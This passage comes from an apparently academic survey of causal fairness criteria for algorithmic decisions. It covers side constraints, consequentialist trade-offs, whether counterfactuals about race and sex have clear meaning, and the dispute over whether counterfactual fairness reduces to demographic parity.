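A supporter of these criteria can accept the theorem and still keep the constraint. Some moral rules, called *side constraints*, limit how people may pursue even a goal that everyone shares. For example, a court may not knowingly convict an innocent person, however many crimes this would deter. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), a law review article, applies the term to fairness. Anyone who adopts a side constraint expects it to rule out some attractive policies, so losing those policies does not by itself refute the constraint. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, similarly replies that counterfactual fairness limits the information a prediction may use and was never meant to guarantee an efficient allocation.

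The theorem's stakeholders judge policies as a whole, and a policy that all of them prefer can still be worse for many applicants. If the agency replaced the lottery with equal average benefit, the chance of a job would fall from 55% to 50% for highly qualified worse-off applicants and from 45% to 40% for less qualified better-off ones. These 400 people would lose so that the other 600 could gain 5 or 10 percentage points each. The policy that creates the most jobs rejects all 200 highly qualified worse-off applicants but trains all 300 equally qualified better-off applicants. Any of those 200 people could reasonably object, even though the policy maximizes the total number of jobs.

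This reply is convincing for a rule against treating equally qualified people differently because of their group. Each applicant can understand the rule and tell whether the agency has broken it in her case.

The reply is much weaker for counterfactual equalized odds, which concerns rates among people nobody can identify in advance. The best policy under this criterion gives the worse-off group the same number of places and jobs as the policy that creates 124 extra jobs does. But it creates 27 fewer jobs in the better-off group, because it trains people there who gain less, and it's hard to see whose claim would justify this loss.

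Nilforoshan and colleagues also warn that the constraints may harm the groups they were meant to protect. This objection is strong against people who support a constraint because they expect it to help those groups, but weaker against those who think race should not influence a decision even when that would be beneficial.

### Stating the trade-off directly

Nilforoshan et al. and Corbett-Davies et al. would rather an organisation include concern for equality in its objective than restrict its choice of policies. They call this approach *consequentialist* because the organisation judges policies by their results. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots et al., 2021) develops the approach for a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which could pay for clients' rides to court. A client who misses a hearing risks arrest and sometimes weeks or months in jail.

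The researchers used data on 22,283 cases and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one attends. The office could offer rides where they improve attendance most per dollar, but this favours people who live near the courthouse, and Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away. With a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

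To take account of this difference, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues score a policy by

$$U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\sum_g \lambda_g\,\big|\bar c_g(\pi)-\bar c(\pi)\big|$$

Here *r* is the value of each decision and its result, *c̄_g* is average spending per person in group *g*, and *c̄* is average spending per person overall. A larger *λ_g* means the policymaker would give up more court appearances to bring group *g*'s spending closer to the overall average. A linear program finds the best policy within the budget, which took one or two seconds for 1,000 kinds of people, 10 groups and 5 possible actions.

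The agency could use the same approach to decide how much it cares about equal training rates. If it starts from the policy that creates the most jobs, moving ten places from the better-off group to the worse-off group reduces the number of jobs by one, until each group has 250 places. The agency should choose equal training rates if it thinks this tradeoff is worthwhile, and otherwise keep the policy with the most jobs. Its staff can discuss the tradeoff without first agreeing on a general definition of fairness.

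Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also asked 136 Americans how they would divide free rides in an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. Most respondents would accept fewer court appearances to give Black clients more rides. Answers varied widely among both Democrats and Republicans, but the average respondent in each party would give Black clients about half of the rides.

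The researchers conclude that a general rule may not reflect what stakeholders want in a particular case. The variation in answers supports this conclusion, but the average answer also matches a simple rule of equal treatment rates. Some respondents may have followed that rule without considering the appearances that would be missed as a result.

An objective and a constraint can also lead to the same policy. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Hardt, Blumenstock and colleagues (2020) prove that the best policies for weighing an organisation's profit against social welfare are equivalent to a large class of policies that maximise profit under a fairness constraint. In the agency's case, a large enough penalty on unequal training rates gives the same result as requiring equal rates. However, setting a penalty requires an official to consider how many jobs to give up for equal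 rates, which the official may overlook when imposing a constraint.

The case for judging a policy by its results is strongest when people don't have to compete for places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider screening for diabetes, where a health service could in principle test everyone. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, each person with a risk above 2% should have one. Groups with different risks will then have different screening rates, and usually different false positive rates. To equalise these rates, the service would have to test people who are better off without a test or skip people who need one, and neither change would benefit patients in another group.

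When people compete, someone has to decide how much weight to give equality. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) use consequentialism to criticise common fairness criteria, but they acknowledge that it may not give a workable way to choose, because outcomes are uncertain, people value them differently, and it is unclear how to combine those values. An official who sets the weight on equality, λ, in private can hide a controversial choice as easily as one who picks a fairness criterion.

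The approach also needs the same causal estimates as the constraints it replaces. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of participants a randomised trial needs to find a nearly optimal policy. A penalty on unequal spending doesn't change this bound, because the organisation can calculate its spending from the rule itself. A penalty on unequal outcomes loses this advantage, because the organisation would have to estimate how much each group benefits. Unmeasured confounding could bias those estimates too.

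## Whether the question "had this person been of another race or sex" has a clear meaning

Counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and caps on counterfactual privilege all depend on what would have happened to someone had they belonged to another group. Better records can help a designer only if that question has an answer. Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that it often has none for race and sex. Other researchers accept the question but disagree about whether counterfactual fairness requires anything more than selecting each group at the same rate.

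### Race and sex as separate causes

Social scientists and courts often define discrimination by a question of this kind. According to the National Academies' *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination*, researchers who measure discrimination must work out what would have happened to a nonwhite person had that person been white. Phenomenal World (2019) recounts how Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, supports the same view with a United States court ruling. The central question in that ruling was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same.

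Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, regards race as a social category that slavery, colonisation, segregation and similar practices created. On this view, unequal housing, schooling and treatment are part of what it is to belong to a race, so a comparison that equalises all of them and changes only a name or a skin colour leaves out most of the category. This differs from the familiar objection that nobody can change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann sets that objection aside because researchers can run an *audit study*, in which they present employers with matching candidates who differ only in some sign of race, such as a name.

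*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to sex. Its main example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places. In the usual causal graph, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department, and the direct effect represents discrimination.

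Such a graph assumes *modularity*, which means that each arrow could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an example of why this assumption can fail. Suppose a graph has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, but all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead. According to the graph, being Catholic would keep all its other effects, but it would no longer be clear what "Catholic" meant. This is because attending Mass is partly *constitutive* of Catholicism, which means that it helps make the religion what it is and is not merely an effect of it, as a broken window is of a thrown stone.

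They make the same argument about sex and mathematics. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider both facts part of what sex means in our society, so they doubt that asking how women would fare if equal numbers of men and women applied can tell us whether real admissions are discriminatory. They add that an admissions officer who rejected applicants for having attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but because earlobes have no social meaning, those applicants would not suffer the kind of wrong that makes sex discrimination a special concern.

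This argument shows that a decision can be discriminatory even if sex has no direct effect on it, but it is much less damaging to studies that find a direct effect. If an employer rejects an application that would have succeeded under another name, something has probably gone wrong, whatever theory of race one holds. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks this is because most people believe that candidates with the same credentials deserve the same response, not because the studies isolate the effect of race.

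Silva rightly rejects a related argument, calling it "an old favorite zombie". The argument is that no aspect of race can meaningfully be a cause, because race has many aspects and nobody could change them all at once. Rejecting it doesn't answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because Kohler-Hausmann accepts that a name or a skin colour has effects and denies only that these are the effects of race.

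### Which counterpart to choose

Path-specific methods seem to answer part of the criticism, because they can also remove the effects of race on schooling or work history. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu argues that they face a further problem. Jamal, a Black pupil at a mostly Black high school, has a grade average of 3.7. A path-specific method compares him with a white counterpart, Greg, to check whether an employer treated Jamal fairly. Greg's grades and school depend on what the method adjusts for. He might have the same 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there if the method adjusts for the gap between Black and white pupils at that school, or a 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby if it adjusts for the national gap.

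All of these gaps are real, so the data don't determine which Greg to use. Hu concludes that people first judge which inequalities are wrong and then draw the causal graph to match, so it is unclear what the counterfactual adds.

A causal model can help show where a gap comes from. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, points out that a difference in test scores may reflect a biased question or a real difference in ability, and that even unlimited data on the difference alone would not show which. Someone who objects only to biased questions needs a causal model to find them. But Suk acknowledges that a model can't show which causal paths are acceptable.

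### Perceived race and single cues

Many researchers study the people who make decisions instead of asking what a person would have been like if they had been of another race or sex. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view defines the effect of race as the effect of perceiving it. For example, a researcher might ask whether a prosecutor reading a file would have chosen a different charge if they had thought the suspect was white. The political scientists Sen and Wasow compare race to a bundle of sticks and study one stick at a time, such as a name or an accent.

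These questions have clear answers, because a researcher can change the name on a file. But a name can convey more than race. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) reports that people rated "Josué" as markedly more foreign and somewhat more working-class than typical white names. A researcher who wants the effect of race alone would see these associations as a flaw in the experiment, but someone who thinks they are part of the racial category would not.

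### Effects of race without holding all else equal

Leavitt argues that critics of causal models and researchers who study single cues both wrongly assume that an effect of race requires everything else to be held equal. A person's racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, which stays the same when other traits vary, so a white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still white. Researchers can therefore compare how the same prosecutor would respond to a typical Black suspect and a typical white one, even if the suspects' neighbourhoods and criminal records differ.

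Write *y(s,x)* for decision makers' average response to someone from group *s* with other traits *x*. Leavitt defines a family of effects with two extremes:

$$\text{All else equal:}\quad \sum_x \rho(x)\,\big[y(s,x)-y(s',x)\big]$$

$$\text{Within race:}\quad \sum_x q_s(x)\,y(s,x)-\sum_x q_{s'}(x)\,y(s',x)$$

The all-else-equal effect assigns both groups the same mix of traits, *ρ*, while the within-race effect uses each group's own mix, *q*. *Mixed effects* lie between these extremes, holding some traits fixed and letting others differ.

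For example, employers can be the decision makers, responding to the job-training agency's applicants. Without training, among highly qualified applicants, the better-off are 10 percentage points more likely to find a job than the worse-off. Among less qualified applicants, the gap is 20 points. Half of all applicants are highly qualified, so the all-else-equal effect is 15 points on average. The within-group effect is 20 points because it also includes the effect of the worse-off group's lower qualifications.

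Leavitt shows how much the choice can matter by reanalysing an experiment by Zárate and colleagues. Hispanic adults in the United States heard a recorded speech by a fictional politician named either Josh Martin or Josué Martínez. The researchers described Martin as white and Martínez as Latino. The speech was entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Leavitt took the weights from real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

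| Candidate | Rating with American accent (0–1) | Rating with native accent (0–1) | Real candidates with native accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 83% |

With accent held equal, respondents showed no preference for the Hispanic candidate (effect −0.01, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.03). When each candidate had the mix of accents typical of their group, the effect was 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.15). Both estimates are equally credible because they come from the same experiment, which randomly assigned the recording each person heard.

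The 0.10 preference for Hispanic candidates comes entirely from accent. A native accent raised ratings by 0.13 or 0.14 for either candidate, and real Hispanic candidates have one far more often. Someone who considers accent separate from ethnicity would call this a preference for native speakers, while Leavitt calls it a preference for Hispanic candidates as they actually are. More data could not settle the disagreement, because both sides predict the same ratings.

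The "no preference" result applies only to speeches with some Spanish. Zárate and colleagues found that respondents preferred the Hispanic candidate when both candidates spoke only English. When the Anglo candidate spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of respondents took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English. This supports the critics' claim that such traits are hard to separate from the category.

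Leavitt's argument justifies causal studies of discrimination but not counterfactual fairness. The experiment shows how voters respond to two different candidates, not what Josh Martin would have been like if he had been born into a Hispanic family.

### What this means for a policy designer

A designer can calculate Leavitt's effects for a written rule without an experiment, because the rule determines every decision. If the agency trains all the highly qualified applicants and nobody else, the all-else-equal effect is zero. The within-group effect is 20 percentage points, because 60% of the better-off group and 40% of the worse-off group get a place. For any rule, the within-group effect is the difference between the groups' selection rates.

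On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, an agency that blocks the direct arrow from group to decision cannot assume that the path through qualification is neutral. If poor schooling is part of what it means to belong to the worse-off group, a rule that rewards qualifications also acts on group membership. They don't claim that every such rule is wrong, but the agency would need a moral argument for its rule and could not rely on the absence of a direct effect.

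A designer who studies single cues can stop one entry in the file, such as a name, from affecting the decision, and check that changing the entry never changes the decision. This is easy to test, but it shows only that the rule ignores that entry.

Mixed effects let a designer hold fixed the traits that justify a decision while the others differ. In Leavitt's health care example, the Institute of Medicine does not count differences due to patients' clinical needs or preferences as disparities, so researchers hold health fixed but let income differ between races. Suppose the agency accepts qualification, but not address, as a reason for giving someone a place. It trains only highly qualified applicants from one district, where 80% of the better-off applicants who are highly qualified live, but only 30% of the worse-off ones. The rule treats people with the same qualification and address alike,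 but among the highly qualified, better-off applicants' chance of a place is 50 percentage points higher.

Path-specific fairness involves a similar choice about which influences are acceptable, but it also requires knowing where each applicant would have lived as a member of the other group. A mixed effect requires only each group's actual addresses, but it counts every difference in addresses between the groups, whether or not group membership caused it.

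Causal benefit fairness and the cap on counterfactual privilege also depend on what would have been true of people had they belonged to another group. Counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness, benefit fairness, equal average benefit and both constraints proposed by Gultchin and colleagues do not depend on such claims, because their counterfactuals change only the action.

These methods still depend on someone deciding who belongs to which group. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 case in which the United States government accused a North Carolina sheriff of discriminating against Latino drivers. The judge excluded a study because its observers had recorded which drivers "looked" Hispanic without stating any standard, and the government lost.

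### Whether counterfactual fairness is only equal rates

*Demographic parity* requires predictions or decisions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal selection rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to demographic parity.

They first show that counterfactual fairness leads to parity. A counterfactually fair prediction typically relies on background factors, such as ability, that group membership doesn't affect. If those factors have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions.

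Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness leads to equal selection rates across groups for the simplest causal graphs, but not in general. Counterfactual fairness allows a rule to use causes of the sensitive attribute. For example, parents' birthplace may be related to a person's race without being an effect of it. A rule that uses birthplace could then select the groups at different rates, although changing any one person's race would not change the decision. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness need not lead to equal rates either.

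The other half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument starts with any prediction that satisfies parity. They define a person's background factor as the prediction itself. Changing the person's group doesn't change this factor, so the prediction stays the same and is counterfactually fair under this model.

The agency can test this idea on its policy with equal training rates, which trains 250 of the 300 highly qualified better-off applicants and 250 of the 300 less qualified worse-off ones. The policy trains half of each group, so it satisfies parity. The 200 highly qualified worse-off applicants have no chance of a place. The policy is counterfactually fair to them only if they would also have had no chance in the better-off group. Only less qualified applicants have no chance in that group, so all 200 would have to be less qualified if they had belonged to it. By the same reasoning, all 300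 less qualified worse-off applicants would have to be highly qualified if they had belonged to the better-off group.

It is hard to believe that a better-off upbringing would have reversed everyone's qualification, but the records can't rule this out, because reversal produces the right number of people at each level. If a better-off upbringing never lowers anyone's qualification, a highly qualified worse-off applicant would have had an 83% chance of a place had they been in the better-off group, instead of none.

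Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is given. Their result applies to a designer who has only a predictor and can choose the model. Silva objects that a quantity invented to make a proof work isn't a real cause of anything. The objection is convincing because a designer who may pick any model can make unfair treatment pass the test.

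### The benchmarks

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six ways of predicting law students' first-year grades. They divided the students into four groups by race and sex and tested whether the predictions had the same distribution in each group.

| Method | Prediction error | Similar distributions across groups? |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, including race and sex | 0.881 | No |
| Counterfactual fairness with additive noise | 0.908 | No |
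| Adjust each group's average and spread | 0.919 | Yes |
| Match ranks between groups | 0.921 | Yes |
| Leave out race and sex | 0.933 | No |
| Counterfactual fairness with estimated knowledge | 0.936 | Yes |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two simple adjustments, in the third and fourth rows, outperform the methods from the original work on counterfactual fairness. On these data, however, the method with additive noise was more accurate than either adjustment. It failed the parity test because the supposed background factors differed between groups, which suggests that its causal model was wrong. A designer can use parity to check a model this way if the model assumes that those factors have the same distribution in each group. Silva adds that leaving out race and sex was never a counterfactually fair method, although Rosenblatt and Witter included it as one.

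The simple adjustments also rank people within each group in the same order as the unadjusted predictions, which Rosenblatt and Witter think makes a method more trustworthy. But when Silva compared such a ranking with students' actual grades, the two often disagreed, so preserving the predicted order is not much of an advantage.

### Silva's counterexample

In Silva's main counterexample, scores follow a normal distribution in each group. Suppose worse-off applicants to a college average 50 and better-off applicants average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The college admits everyone who scores more than one standard deviation above their own group's average, so the pass marks are 60 and 70. It admits 16% of each group, which satisfies parity.

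Suppose the groups' scores differ only because of group membership, and a worse-off applicant scored 65. Whether the rule is counterfactually fair to her depends on the correlation between the scores people would have in the two groups, and no one can observe that correlation.

| Correlation | Her average score if better-off | Her chance of admission if better-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100% |
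| 0.6 | 69 | 45% |
| 0 | 60 | 16% |

The college admits her, so the rule is fair to her only if the correlation is 1. The recorded scores would look the same in every row. Silva's numerical example says that both groups average 1, but the printed formula for the average counterfactual score is correct when they average 0. The argument doesn't depend on this error.

A correlation of 1 means that the same unrecorded factors would affect a person's score in either group. Methods with additive noise assume a correlation of 1. If each group has its own unrecorded factors, the correlation can be lower, and Silva notes that no experiment could tell the two cases apart. Parity therefore leads to counterfactual fairness only under a strong causal assumption, which Rosenblatt and Witter's title does not mention.

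Silva also shows how the criterion can recognise individual achievement. Suppose two applicants score 70, and one has a disability that makes studying harder. She would have scored 80 without it, and the other applicant would have scored 60 with it. A prediction based on the average of each person's two scores gives her 75 and the other applicant 65. Silva concedes that the disability will also make the course harder, and suggests that institutions share the burden if the student fails, for example by helping her transfer to another programme.

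### Whether Silva answers the lottery theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness can force a lottery. Silva's note doesn't mention their paper or answer the theorem. It says that a designer can satisfy the criterion by flipping a coin, but can usually do better by making the best prediction that the permitted information allows. This helps only if the college can work out a person's ability or counterfactual score from its records, which it cannot do in the cases the theorem covers.

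Silva also separates predictions from decisions. A college might predict grades in a counterfactually fair way and then reserve some places for poorer students. For decisions, Silva refers readers to other methods, including those of Gultchin and colleagues. It is reasonable to limit counterfactual fairness to predictions, but this leaves designers without guidance if they want to use it directly to allocate places on a course.

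### Same luck or new luck

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, connect the two criteria in another way. In their example, a student's homework marks depend on ability, sex and chance events, such as a distracting neighbour. To find the student's counterfactual marks, they keep ability fixed, change the student's sex and draw the chance events again. They prove that counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity among people with the same ability:

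$$P(\hat Y\le y\mid V=v,S=s)=P(\hat Y\le y\mid V=v,S=s')\quad\text{for every }v\text{ and }y$$

Here *V* is ability and *Ŷ* is the prediction. This condition is stricter than ordinary parity. Suppose half the men and half the women are able, and a college admits only the able men and the less able women. It satisfies ordinary parity because it admits half of each sex, but it fails the stricter condition because it treats equally able men and women differently.

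The method ranks each student's prediction among those for students of the same sex and ability. It then replaces the prediction with a weighted average of the predictions at that rank in each group. The guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of records, so halving it takes about eight times as many records.

The proof assumes that the designer can calculate ability exactly from the records, but homework marks allow only a rough estimate. It also assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group, which means that any difference between groups in recorded performance would have to come from the effects of group membership or from chance.

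A small example shows how redrawing chance events changes the criterion. Suppose a college knows that certain applicants all have an ability of 60. An exam adds or subtracts 10 points by luck, and belonging to the worse-off group costs another 10. Worse-off applicants therefore score 60 or 40, and better-off applicants score 70 or 50. The pass mark is 55 for the worse-off group and 65 for the better-off group. Consider a worse-off applicant who was lucky and scored 60:

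| What the comparison keeps | Chance in her own group | Chance in the other group | Fair to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her ability and her luck | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Her actual score in her own group, but only her ability in the other | 100% | 50% | No |
| Only her ability, in both groups | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The original work on counterfactual fairness illustrates the criterion with models that keep both ability and luck. Generali Lince and colleagues keep only ability and redraw luck even when the person's group stays the same. The middle row matches the lottery theorem, in which an applicant has one actual score but several possible scores in the other group. By that standard, the college would have to give everyone with an ability of 60 the same chance, whatever they scored.

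Redrawing luck on both sides of the comparison can hide unfairness to individuals. If the college admitted lucky worse-off applicants and unlucky better-off ones, half of each group would still get in, so the rule would pass the test. But the applicant who scored 60 would have been rejected if they had been in the better-off group and had the same luck.

The formula for parity at equal ability covers both sides of the earlier dispute if *V* can stand for whatever the comparison holds fixed about a person. If *V* includes everything that affects the score apart from group, each person has exactly one counterpart, and the rule must treat the two alike. If *V* includes nothing, the formula becomes ordinary demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's near-equivalence depends on being free to choose *V*, while Silva insists that *V* describe something real about the person.

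A college that uses the formula must therefore decide whether to treat luck in an exam, or a talent that only one kind of school would have developed, as something the applicant would have had in any group. It can't determine this from its records or by running an experiment.
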